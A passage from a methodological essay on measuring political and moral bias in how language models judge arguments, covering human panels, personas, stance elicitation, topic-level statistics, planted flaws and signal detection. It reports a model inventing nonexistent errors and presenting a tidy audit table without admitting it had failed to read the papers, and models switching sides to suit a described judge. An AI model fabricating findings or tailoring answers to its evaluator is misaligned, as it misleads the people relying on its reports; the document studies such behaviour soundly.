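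Another weakness of human panels is that people and models may respond to different things. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used online discussions in which the original posters had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. Models and posters agreed only slightly about which replies did so, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.079 and 0.178 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Other people might also be poor at predicting what changes a stranger's mind, so this is not quite a test of argument rating. But Pate and colleagues did compare ratings, and each model they tested agreed with people on which side's arguments to rate higher in at most half of the conditions. Some of the difference between a model's gap and a panel's is therefore likely to reflect different tastes in arguments rather than bias. The experimenter can estimate how much by making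 the same comparison on topics where the model has no stance.

A second model with the opposite stance is cheaper, and its other preferences are probably closer to the first model's, but such a model is hard to find. If both models favour the permissive law, their gaps are *q* + *b*₁ and *q* + *b*₂, and subtracting one from the other gives only the difference between their biases. Two equally biased models would have identical gaps, which an experimenter might mistake for confirmation that the argument both models prefer is better.

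Most models lean the same way. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models from five countries a Swiss voting questionnaire and compared their answers with those of members of parliament. All 66 fell in one narrow region left of the parliament's centre. The models differed less from each other on the left–right axis than members of the same party did in most of the six main parties.

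*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had eight models play roles in political scenarios and scored them from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven leaned significantly left, with averages between about 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. But the scoring models gave a deliberately balanced answer 15.5, so zero may not be the true centre. Measured from 15.5, Grok would be about 23 points to the right. Other evidence on Grok is also mixed. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit that chose its judge models partly for their ideological diversity, cites evaluations that place Grok with the left-leaning majority and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight.

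A model's stance on the specific question matters more than its general leaning. Two models that agree about most of politics may still disagree about assisted dying. An experimenter can look for topics on which the models disagree, but both may well hold weak stances on those topics, so their biases there could be unusually small. The most worrying topics are those on which every model firmly agrees, and for those no model with the opposite stance is available for comparison.

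The experimenter can get around the shortage by assigning the same model the persona of a committed opponent of the permissive law. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that a persona's political ideology, age and personality traits significantly affected the moral judgement scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

A persona also has to leave *q* unchanged, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports models' answers to a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French, with and without personas from Argentine politics. Qwen-2.5 showed no clear differences between languages without a persona, but it did under four of the five personas. If the personas had simply moved the model to the left or right, the differences between languages would have stayed the same.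 A persona that changes how a model responds to the language of a question might also change how it responds to the quality of an argument.

The model may also overact. When playing a committed opponent of the permissive law, it might rate every argument for the law 1 out of 7, which few real opponents would do. The formula would then average the model's own bias with a much larger one, making the model look more biased than it is.

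Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) could give a copy of the model the opposite stance without asking it to play a part, but it can also change more than the experimenter intends. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) tested the hypothesis that training models to prefer coastal or southern sports teams would shift each towards the politics of its region. Instead, the coastal and southern models behaved much alike. Their political answers differed from the original model's on many questions, but in no clear partisan direction, and they were somewhat less coherent. Training on assisted dying itself should move that stance more predictably, but a copy that reasons worse than the original is a poor measure of *q*. To check for such side effects, the experimenter should also give both versions argument pairs on unrelated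 topics, where their gaps ought to match.

Ratings from people on both sides are probably the best of the five options for the main estimate, because the experimenter can see how the ratings change with the strength of the raters' views. A persona is an easy way to get a second estimate, and a large disagreement between the two estimates is worth reporting.

### Establishing the prior stance

None of these comparisons works if the experimenter is wrong about which side the model is on. A bias towards the permissive law would then look like a bias against the model's own position.

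The stance question has to come before the arguments, in a separate conversation. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) first asks a model directly for its stance, then asks again with a short argument for the other side. *Echoes of Agreement* illustrates why the order matters. Four models rated 62 political propositions from −2 to 2, where positive numbers mean agreement, in ten runs that included different wordings. The table gives each model's average rating when the prompt contained no argument, a supporting one or a refuting one.

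| Model | No argument | Supporting argument | Refuting argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | 0.39 | −1.04 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | 0.79 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.57 | 0.07 |

Most of the averages moved towards the position argued for, though Llama 3.2 agreed more with the claim even after reading an argument against it. The prompt asked for the "correct opinion", which may have encouraged the models to defer to the argument it contained. Even so, if an experimenter asked for the model's stance after it had read the case for the permissive law, that argument would often have produced the support the experimenter recorded. The experimenter would then call the argument congenial.

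The question should also contain no information about who is asking. Carro and colleagues let models choose which side of a moral question to defend before a judge. The models frequently switched sides when the prompt described a judge whose character conflicted with their earlier answer, but rarely did so without that description.

A graded answer is better than a yes or no because bias may grow with the strength of the model's stance. Repeated runs measure consistency rather than strength, since a model might answer "slightly agree" every time. A few runs can also make a stance look more consistent than it is. A model that answers yes 80% of the time will give five yeses in a row about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), but 20 in a row only about 1% of the time. Setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words) to zero hides inconsistency, because a model that answers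 yes 60% of the time at its normal setting would then answer yes almost every time.

Experimenters should drop questions on which the model's stance is unstable, since "congenial" has no clear meaning for them. Carro and colleagues lost more than half of their questions this way, and they still call their method of measuring beliefs relatively weak. The rule also tends to keep questions with obvious answers, so the results apply only where the model has a settled view. Experimenters should set the rule before seeing any ratings. For example, they might keep a question only if the model's average answer is at least 1 point from the midpoint, on the same side, in every wording. They can still use the discarded questions to estimate how far the model's tastes differ from the panel's.

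Even if a model's political leaning is stable on one kind of question, it may differ on another. In the other half of Barmettler's study, nine leading models read official summaries of 48 Swiss referenda and voted on them, and eight answered often enough to analyse. These eight generally agreed more with parties further to the left on the questionnaire, but most of them agreed most with centre and centre-right parties on the referenda. The correlation between how far right a party was and how much a model agreed with it averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and 0.34 on the referenda (p = 0.008 for the difference).

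A model's place on the questionnaire did not predict which way it leaned on the referenda, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The questionnaire offered four answers and the referenda only two, and Barmettler can't fully separate the effect of this difference from a real change in behaviour.

Two of the models rejected most proposals. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral Large rejected 78% and 88%. A model like this might say no when asked whether a country should legalise assisted dying, and no again when asked whether it should ban the practice. It would appear to oppose assisted dying in the first case and support it in the second. The experimenter should therefore ask separately whether each law is the morally better one, to distinguish a habit of saying no from a stance on the issue.

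### Counting topics instead of answers

Suppose an experimenter has 20 moral topics with one pair each and collects 100 gaps per pair, or 2,000 in all. Each gap is now the model's rating of the congenial argument minus its rating of the uncongenial one, minus the reference readers' gap for the same pair. The average gap is 0.3 points. The model's bias has a standard deviation of 1 across topics, and its gap on any one pair has a standard deviation of 1 across runs.

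1. If the experimenter treats the gaps as 2,000 independent observations, the standard deviation of a single gap is √(1 + 1) = 1.41 and the standard error is 1.41 / √2000 = 0.03. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.36.
2. If the experimenter first averages the 100 gaps for each topic, 20 numbers remain. Repetition has almost removed the run-to-run variation but has left the variation between topics untouched, so the standard error is √((1 + 1/100) / 20) = 0.22. The interval runs from −0.17 to 0.77.

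The first interval seems to prove a bias, but the second is consistent with no bias. The first is roughly right for these 20 pairs, but it doesn't measure how the model would treat a new topic, which is normally what the experimenter wants to know. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the reasoning behind the second calculation and warns against pooling repeated answers as in the first. In real data from a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

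Survey researchers use a shortcut for this called the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models. It equals 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of answers per topic and ρ is the share of the variance between topics. Here *n* is 100 and ρ is 0.5, so the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5, and the 2,000 gaps are equivalent to 2,000 / 50.5, or about 40, independent ones. One gap per topic would have given 20 independent gaps, so the other 1,980 only doubled the information.

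A random-effects model does the same accounting when topics have several pairs each or unequal numbers of runs. It splits each gap into four parts:

gap = average bias + topic effect + pair effect + run-to-run variation

The topic effect is how far the model's bias on a topic differs from its average bias. The pair effect is how far one pair differs from others on the same topic, and it includes any error in the reference readers' gap for that pair. Both effects are random, meaning that the analysis treats the topics and pairs as samples from a larger population. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) uses this structure to compare models on questions grouped by subject. In the R package lme4, the formula for matched pairs is `gap ~ 1 + (1 | topic) + (1 | topic:pair)`. Separating the topic and pair effects requires at least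 two pairs on some topics.

Leaving out a term can make a result look more or less precise than it is. When Mandujano Reyes omitted the question-level term, the standard error for comparing two models rose from 0.0130 to 0.0157, which understated the precision of the comparison. Omitting the topic effect from a matched-pair analysis overstates the precision instead. An analysis of the raw ratings rather than the gaps has to let the effect of congeniality vary by topic. If only the average rating varies by topic, the analysis allows for some topics attracting higher ratings but not for the model being more biased on some topics than on others.

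With *T* topics, *P* pairs per topic and *K* runs per pair, the variance of the estimated bias is the topic variance divided by *T*, plus the pair variance divided by *TP*, plus the run variance divided by *TPK*. Suppose the topic, pair and run variances are 0.6, 0.4 and 1. Each design below produces 2,000 gaps.

| Topics | Pairs per topic | Runs per pair | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 100 | 0.22 |
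| 20 | 5 | 20 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 1 | 5 | 0.05 |

Writing 400 good pairs takes much more work than rerunning existing pairs 100 times, which is presumably why experimenters are tempted by repetition. The number of topics needed depends on the size of bias that matters. With one pair per topic and ten runs per pair, an experiment needs about 35 topics to have an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of half a point, and about 140 to have the same chance of detecting a quarter of a point.

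The usual confidence intervals are also too narrow when there are few topics. Didenko and colleagues report a rule of thumb that the standard correction needs about 50 groups, and say that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard intervals for fewer than a few hundred data points and offers a Bayesian model for grouped questions as an alternative. Its tests on grouped questions use right-or-wrong scores, so the problem may be milder for averaged ratings.

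The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a separate topic. Carro and colleagues sorted their scenarios into 34 groups according to which moral rules were in conflict, and found that models decided consistently within each group. For example, whenever obeying the law conflicted with keeping a promise, they chose the law. Twenty stories about that conflict are therefore closer to one topic than to twenty. An experimenter who only wants to know how a model treats arguments about assisted dying can ignore other topics, but needs many different pairs about assisted dying, because the result has to generalise to new pairs on that topic.

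## Planting matched flaws and scoring their detection

Ratings have no correct answer to check against, so the experimenter plants the same known flaw in both arguments of a pair and counts how often the model finds it in each. A model that objects to everything would find every planted flaw, so each argument also needs a clean control, which is the same text without the flaw. This makes four texts per pair, and the model reads each one in a fresh conversation.

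### A flawed comparison in the assisted-dying pair

The missing comparison group in the assisted-dying study is a suitable flaw to plant, but the experimenter first has to repair it to create a clean version. One sentence can repair it, and changing that sentence produces two different flaws.

| Version | Sentence that follows the description of the 400 patients |
|---|---|
| Clean control | Over the same months, 400 similar patients in a region whose law had not changed answered the same questionnaire, and their average score stayed at 50. |
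| Flaw of omission | The questionnaire had twenty questions, took about fifteen minutes to complete, and gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more fear. |
| Flaw of commission | Over the same months, 400 healthy adults in a region whose law had not changed answered the same questionnaire, and their average score stayed at 50. |

A flaw of omission leaves out something the argument needs, in this case the comparison group. A flaw of commission adds something wrong, such as a comparison group of healthy adults, who can't show how fear changes in dying people as their illness advances.

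The same sentence goes in the same place in both arguments, so the flaws match in type, place and wording. The harmless sentence about the questionnaire keeps the text about as long as the clean control, so the model can't use length as a clue. A reader might still suppose that the researchers had a comparison group and the summary left it out, so the text should state fully who took part, and the prompt should ask about the argument as written.

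Severity is harder to match because the missing comparison group is a more serious flaw when fear rose. Adding the second country, which banned assisted dying, deals with this because each conclusion's average hit rate then covers one argument that cites a rise and one that cites a fall.

An experimenter can also plant matched flaws in purely moral arguments. "Every act that respects a patient's wishes is permissible, and assisted dying respects a patient's wishes, so it is permissible" is valid. Swapping the two halves of the first premise gives "every permissible act respects a patient's wishes", and the conclusion no longer follows. The experimenter can make the same swap in an opposing argument whose first premise is "every act that endangers trust in doctors is wrong". The swap also changes how believable the premise is, so the experimenter should ask the model only whether the conclusion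 follows.

Each text should contain only one planted flaw. With two, a model might mention only the more obvious one, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether it had missed the other. Weaknesses that all the versions share can stay. For example, all the assisted-dying arguments, including the clean controls, base a moral verdict on a single outcome.

### A planted sentence that named its own flaw

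*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* reports a mistake that other experimenters could easily repeat. The researchers were testing ARGUS, their system for checking policy studies. They wrote a short study with good evidence on eleven points, such as the choice of control group, and then damaged one point at a time.

The first planted flaws were sentences that stated the problem, for example that the two groups already differed before the policy began. A detector that searches for such phrases will find them every time, and the detection rate was 1.000. The equivalent in the assisted-dying pair would be to add "this study had no comparison group". A model could report that flaw by repeating the sentence, without showing that it can judge a study.

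The researchers replaced the added sentences with two kinds of edit. For an omission, they deleted the section that supplied the evidence on one point. For a commission, they rewrote a section to describe a bad design as if nothing were wrong with it. An automatic test now rejects any edited text that contains any of the phrase detector's warning phrases. The phrase detector found 2 of the 11 new flaws, and ARGUS, running on GPT-4o, found 8.

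On a larger set of 33 flaws, ARGUS found 89% of the commissions but only 45% of the omissions. ARGUS first searches the paper for relevant passages, and when it found none, it answered "unknown" without asking the model for a judgement, so the gap doesn't show that omissions are inherently harder to find. When the researchers skipped the search and gave the model the empty section, it flagged every omission. But the prompt also specified which point to check and what evidence a credible paper would report, which a general request to assess an argument would not.

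### Flaws planted in published experiments

Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, planted flaws on a much larger scale. They took 981 papers featured at three leading machine learning conferences and produced 1,858 pairs, each with an experiment from a paper and a slightly altered version of it. Language models did most of the work:

1. One model extracted the facts of an experiment, such as its data, procedure, measurements and controls, and marked anything the paper didn't specify.
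2. The facts became a prose proposal, and several checks compared it with the paper.
3. A model planned a flaw from the list of facts and only then edited the prose. This order helps to keep the change in the method and out of the style.
4. Further checks rejected the pair if a single experiment could satisfy both descriptions, if a reader would need the original paper to see the flaw, or if odd wording gave the altered version away.

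The typical proposal was about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text. The most common flaw was a confounded comparison, in which something else changes along with the thing being tested. The least common was data leakage, which includes using the same data to choose a system's settings and then to test it.

Ebadian and colleagues only needed the altered version of each experiment to be worse than the original, so the original didn't have to be perfect. A clean control doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the version with the planted flaw is worse.

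Ebadian and colleagues recruited 92 people with graduate training in machine learning to check 210 pairs, one person per pair. Each person first chose the sounder design without knowing which one was altered. They chose the original in 123 cases and the altered version in 73, and were unsure in 14. They then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and serious enough to make the design worse. They accepted 166 of the 210 flaws, or 79%. The sample contained a disproportionate share of pairs that strong models had got wrong. After correcting for this, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the full set is valid (95% interval 81% to 91%).

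The validators' first choice is probably the better evidence, because nobody had yet told them what to find. Validators who had chosen the original accepted the flaw 93% of the time. Of the 73 who had preferred the altered version, 46 accepted the flaw after reading the explanation. Some of these 46 had presumably overlooked a real problem, but others may have deferred to the explanation. Most of the flaws that validators rejected were changes they considered a legitimate alternative or a trade-off.

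For a moral pair, the validators should include people on both sides of the issue. Each should judge the flaw in only one of the two arguments, so that one judgment can't influence the other. If both sides find the useless comparison group more serious when fear rose, the flaws probably differ in severity. If each side finds it more serious in the argument it rejects, the validators have the bias that the experiment is meant to measure.

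The models usually chose the sounder design, but not reliably. They had to judge each pair in both orders and earned credit only if they were right both times, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but only 73.5% if its refusals count as errors. These scores would have been higher on the unfiltered set, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that were easy for a panel of models.

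The task is harder in a matched-pair experiment because the model reads one argument at a time and can't compare two versions to see what changed. Ebadian and colleagues also asked models to rate each design alone from 0 to 100. Opus 5 rated the original above the altered version in 68.8% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate than when it compared the two designs directly.

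### What counts as a hit

A model scores a hit when it reports the planted flaw. Critiques are free text, so someone has to decide whether an objection is about that flaw. Ebadian and colleagues used a strict rule when they examined the models' reasons. The critique had to identify the altered element, say what was wrong with it as altered, and correctly explain why this matters.

For the version of the assisted-dying study that uses healthy adults for comparison, the criticism "Healthy people can't show how fear changes as an illness gets worse" is a hit. "The comparison group may be too small" is a miss because it criticizes the right element for the wrong reason. "Fear isn't all that matters morally" is a reasonable objection, but it is also a miss because it applies equally to the clean control.

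Ebadian and colleagues applied the rule to 8,781 answers in which a model had chosen the right design in one order but not the other. The model's reasons matched the planted flaw in 85.5% of them. In another 14.4%, the model identified the right element but explained the problem differently, so a rule that only required the right element would have counted nearly all the answers as hits.

The judge that applies the rule is usually another language model with access to the answer key, and judges differ in strictness. Ebadian and colleagues had two other models check 80 answers that their judge had marked inexact. GPT-5.2 agreed on 76 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 57. A lenient judge does little harm if it is equally lenient about both arguments, but it may also be biased on the topic being argued, such as assisted dying. With study-based pairs, an easy way to hide the conclusion from the judge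 is to replace "rose" and "fell" with "changed" in the critique and remove the name of the favoured law.

The scoring also has to allow for a model that notices a flaw and excuses it. Ebadian and colleagues found that models often named the relevant problem and then dismissed it as standard practice, or counted its open disclosure in the design's favor. A model might say that the comparison group in the congenial argument is healthy "but still gives a useful baseline", and that the same group makes the study in the uncongenial argument worthless. Counting only mentions would give both arguments the same score, so it is worth also recording whether the model treats the flaw as a reason to reject the argument.

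### Sensitivity and readiness to object

Measuring how well a model detects flaws requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which is how often the model reports the flaw in the clean control. Both rates must use the same scoring rule. If a hit requires an objection to the comparison group, then a false alarm is an objection to the comparison group in the clean text, and complaints about anything else count as neither.

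Signal detection theory combines the two rates into two numbers. Let *z* convert a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Then:

- Sensitivity is d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate). It is 0 for a model that reports the flaw equally often whether or not it is there, and it rises as the model gets better at telling the two texts apart.
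- The criterion is c = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]. It measures how much the model needs before it reports a flaw. It is 0 when the model misses flaws as often as it raises false alarms, and lower values mean the model is readier to object.

Suppose a model finds the flaw in 80% of flawed uncongenial arguments and 60% of flawed congenial ones, but also reports the flaw in 30% of clean uncongenial arguments and 12% of clean congenial ones. The higher detection rate for uncongenial arguments doesn't by itself show that the model reads them more perceptively, because the model also reports more nonexistent flaws in them.

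1. For uncongenial arguments, *z*(80%) = 0.842 and *z*(30%) = −0.524. So d′ = 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37, and c = −½ × (0.842 − 0.524) = −0.16.
2. For congenial arguments, *z*(60%) = 0.253 and *z*(12%) = −1.175. So d′ = 0.253 + 1.175 = 1.43, and c = −½ × (0.253 − 1.175) = 0.46.

The model is about equally good at telling flawed arguments from clean ones on both sides. The 20-point gap in hits arises because it objects more often to uncongenial arguments, whether or not they contain the flaw. This unequal treatment would still matter to a student whose sound essay drew an unfounded objection, but training the model to spot flaws better would not fix it.

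Although the values of d′ are similar, the model's sensitivity could still differ considerably between the two sides. With 100 independent arguments of each of the four kinds, the 95% interval for the difference in d′ runs from about −0.5 to 0.6. The difference in c is 0.62, with an interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. The formulas also assume that the model's impressions of flawed and clean arguments vary by the same amount. If they don't, a change in readiness alone can alter d′.

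A difference in criterion can be rational. The reader described earlier expects flaws in 30% of uncongenial arguments and 10% of congenial ones. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion for someone who expects a share *p* of flawed arguments is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / d′. With a d′ of 1.4, that is 0.61 for uncongenial arguments and 1.57 for congenial ones, a bigger difference than the one in the example. The experimenter can remove this justification by telling the model that exactly half of the arguments on each side contain a flaw.

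The ARGUS test shows how misleading detection rates can be. The researchers ran the system on four language models. The table gives d′ and c, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Planted flaws found, of 33 | Points flagged in the clean text, of 11 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25 | 1 | 2.03 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 2 | 1.71 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 | 0.43 | −1.12 |
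| Llama 3.1 8B | 31 | 3 | 2.15 | −0.47 |

Claude Opus 4.8 found more flaws than GPT-4o but had by far the lowest sensitivity of the four models, because it flagged nearly everything. It would have reported most of the planted flaws even in a text without them. The values are rough, since each model's false alarms all come from one reading of one clean text.

If a model finds every flaw or never raises a false alarm, *z* is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a response to the count and one to the total, so that 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21. Infinite values are most common with omissions, because a model rarely claims that a comparison group is missing when the text describes one. False alarms are usually more informative for flaws of commission, because a model can always claim that a sound comparison group is unsuitable.

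### Whether the conclusion affects what readers find

People find flaws more easily in arguments against their own politics. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, asked American liberals and conservatives to judge whether political syllogisms were logically sound. Each group was better at spotting bad logic when the conclusion favored the other side, but also wrongly rejected valid arguments for that side. A shift in criterion would produce this pattern of more hits and more false alarms on uncongenial arguments, as in the worked example. Belief bias usually takes this form.

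In *Motivated formal reasoning*, Aspernäs, Erlandsson and Nilsson (2023) found a similar pattern among about a thousand Swedes. Participants' politics predicted their accuracy on political syllogisms but not on non-political ones. People who scored higher on analytical thinking made fewer mistakes overall, but the study found no evidence that they were less biased.

Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, used signal detection to measure individual people's bias. In two studies, 446 and 1,359 German participants judged whether factual claims about climate and migration were true. The correct answer suits the left for some claims and the right for others. For example, it is true that building an electric car takes more energy than building a petrol one, and false that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year. Both correct answers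 suit the right. The measure compares a person's accuracy on the two sets of claims. Bias on one topic correlated only moderately with bias on the other, and a lack of education or political knowledge did not fully explain the bias.

Stolp and colleagues describe their bias score as an asymmetry in d′, but the way they group answers can produce this asymmetry even when the bias is all in the criterion, as in the worked example. There, the answers that suit the model's stance are that uncongenial arguments are flawed and congenial ones are clean. Grouping these answers combines the 80% hit rate for uncongenial arguments with the 12% false alarm rate for congenial ones, for a d′ of 2.02. The answers that go against its stance combine the 60% hit rate for congenial arguments with the 30% false alarm rate for uncongenial ones, for a d′ of 0.78. The gap of 1.24 is exactly twice the difference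 in c between the two kinds of argument. A gap in d′ calculated this way therefore doesn't show that the model is less able to detect flaws in congenial arguments.

### Correct answers that hide bad reasoning

The best evidence on language models comes from mathematics. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) created solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. They took sound solutions and deleted a necessary step, shuffled the steps, or removed from the problem a fact that the solution relies on. They also had a model write circular solutions. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any score below 3 counted as finding the flaw.

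The models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also recognised at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, and at least 97.4% of solutions in which both reasoning and answer were wrong. They did much worse when the reasoning was bad but the answer was right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4% of these solutions, while GPT-5 caught 51.6% and the older GPT o1 only 25.2%. All nine did poorly when a step was missing, even though the prompt explained that such solutions were flawed. People were close to chance on those solutions too, so omissions seem hard to find without a specific reminder.

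195 people caught 74.5% of all the solutions with bad reasoning and right answers, and Sun and colleagues conclude that people outperform most of the models. But people also marked down 16.9% of the sound solutions, whereas no model marked down more than 9.5%. Combining the two rates gives people a d′ of about 1.62. GPT-5's is at least 1.35, and would be 2.09 if it marked down only 2% of sound solutions. People's higher detection rate therefore doesn't show that they judge reasoning better than GPT-5, especially since they worked on an easier set of problems.

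A right answer could mislead a model because the model solves the problem itself, sees that the answers agree, and doesn't look closely at the steps. The models' written reasoning often fits this description. In other cases, the models noticed something odd and explained it away. The argument in one circular solution, written in grand language, was that the number of trucks had to be 20 because no other number would do. GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain.

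Sun and colleagues also changed only the answer. They took flawed solutions that four smaller models had accepted, added 1 to the final number, and left the reasoning alone. The models then rejected 50.5% to 87.3% of them. In a second test, Sun and colleagues left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at the answer with those from the wrong answer. The verdicts changed about as often. In both tests, the final answer affected how the models judged the reasoning.

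This is close to a matched pair, but the two solutions aren't equally good. An answer that is off by one usually doesn't follow from the steps before it, so the altered solution has an extra flaw that a careful reader should mark down. Sun and colleagues also started only with solutions that the models had accepted, so some verdicts might have changed on a second run even without the alteration. The test also differs from a moral dispute because the models could work out the right answer and check the solution against it. A model can't do this for whether assisted dying is permissible, but it can check an argument against its prior stance. If it treats agreement with its stance as a sign of good reasoning, it will miss flaws in arguments that support that stance in the same way.

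### Flaws that are too easy to find

A planted flaw can't reveal bias if the model always finds it. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in statistical models that predict how stroke patients will fare, for example by reversing the effect of age. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models and see their predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, three on each of 24 flawed models. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversal.

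That is a good result for an auditor but would be a bad one for a matched-pair experiment. In the worked example, the hit rate rose from 60% to 80%, a difference of 0.59 on the *z* scale. If the flaws were so obvious that the model found 96% of them in congenial arguments, the same difference would raise the hit rate only to 99%. A substantial bias would then appear as a gap of 3 percentage points, which most experiments are too small to detect.

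Liu and Yang planted large flaws, and their prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for. Smaller flaws and a less specific prompt make the task harder. The experimenter should pilot the flaws and keep those that the model finds perhaps half to three-quarters of the time, but shouldn't choose them based on the tested model's results on the real pairs. Keeping the flaws that it missed in congenial arguments, for instance, would turn random variation into an asymmetry. Piloting on topics where the model has no stance is safer.

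The clean controls in this study also show why false alarms are hard to count. In 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw, GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem. Across all the runs, 60% of its checkable reports failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these described something real but too small to pass, and only 15% of the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang couldn't find at all. An argument about assisted dying will likewise have minor faults that nobody planted, so counting every objection to a clean control as a false alarm will make the model look worse than it is.

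Asking for the single most serious flaw avoids much of this. GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs in which it found the flaw. The restriction also stops a model from scoring hits by listing every objection it can generate.

### Flaws that the model invents

Some flaws that models report don't exist. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted spelling mistakes, reversed claims and absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir" in academic papers, then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 3 of 6 planted flaws when given one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in small batches, and 4 of 144 when given 48 papers in batches of eight.

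When asked to find planted errors, the model returned a neat table with page numbers and explanations, and did not report that it had failed to read the papers. Many of the errors it listed were invented in the style of the planted ones, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster". Parekh and colleagues tested one model once at each scale, and it had to fetch the papers from web links, so it may have failed to open them rather than been overwhelmed by their length.

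A model that reads one short argument per conversation is much less likely to do this, but checking for it takes little effort. The experimenter can prompt the model to quote the sentence at fault and use a program to confirm that the sentence is in the text. An omission can't be quoted, so the judge has to confirm that the element is missing. The experimenter should keep the invented flaws in the data, since they are false alarms regardless of anyone's opinion of the argument. If a model invents flaws more often when the argument favours the restrictive law, a difference in quality between the arguments is unlikely to explain it.

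## Length and content of critiques

Flaw detection measures only whether the model finds one known defect. A model might catch the unsuitable comparison group in both arguments, but then praise one argument and write a page of further objections to the other. To detect this difference, the experimenter has to measure the whole critique, most easily by its length.

Edwards and Smith treated longer reading times and longer lists of thoughts as signs that a reader was searching for objections. The nearest equivalent for a model is the length of its critique, but length doesn't show whether the extra words are objections, whether the objections are sound, or whether the same one is repeated.

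### Reading times and listed thoughts

Taber and Lodge measured both how long students spent on arguments and what thoughts they had about them, in two experiments with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. Each student gave their views on affirmative action or gun control, then rated the strength of eight arguments about that issue, four on each side, from 0 to 100. The arguments came from party platforms and interest groups such as the National Rifle Association, because Taber and Lodge thought that the single-premise arguments of Edwards and Smith were too mild to provoke much bias. They edited the arguments to similar sentence lengths and reading levels, and report that the eight arguments on each issue had equivalent average ratings. They also told the students to set their feelings aside and to expect to explain the controversy to others.

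Prior attitudes still explained 20% to 30% of the variation in how much higher students rated one side's arguments than the other's. Among the third of students who knew the most about politics, they explained 32% to 54%.

A computer timed each student from opening an argument to submitting a rating. On average, students spent only one or two seconds longer on uncongenial arguments, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = .068). The gap was 4 to 7 seconds, or 25% to 50%, among students with more political knowledge or stronger views. Those with little knowledge and weak views spent longer on congenial arguments, so averaging across all students canceled out most of the effect.

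In the second experiment, students also listed their thoughts about two arguments from each side, averaging 2.5 thoughts per argument. Taber and Lodge coded whether each thought attacked or supported the argument, and whether it expressed a feeling, added new information, or commented on the evidence or its source. Students listed more thoughts about uncongenial arguments, almost all of them attacks, while their thoughts about congenial arguments were mostly supportive. This difference in content was much clearer than the one in reading time (p = .002), even though it came from only one of the two experiments. It was also larger among the more knowledgeable students.

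In many of the thoughts, the student said only that they liked or disliked the argument. These thoughts add to the count, but they aren't scrutiny. A model's remark that an argument is "unconvincing" isn't scrutiny either.

### What to count in a model's critique

A written critique offers at least six measures.

| Measure | How to count it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the answer | All words, then again without warnings and introductions | Praise counts as much as criticism |
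| Tokens in the visible reasoning | Everything before the answer | The reasoning may not have produced the verdict |
| Distinct objections | Count restatements once | Coders may split one objection into two |
| Share of points that refute | Refuting points divided by refuting plus supporting points | With a single point, the share is 0% or 100% |
| Severity of objections | For example, 1 for minor, 2 for weakening, 3 for fatal | The coder's own view of the issue may affect it |
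| Hedges and warnings | Number per 100 words | A hedge softens an objection but also softens praise |

Suppose a model that favours the permissive law on assisted dying reads the study in which fear of dying fell, and writes this:

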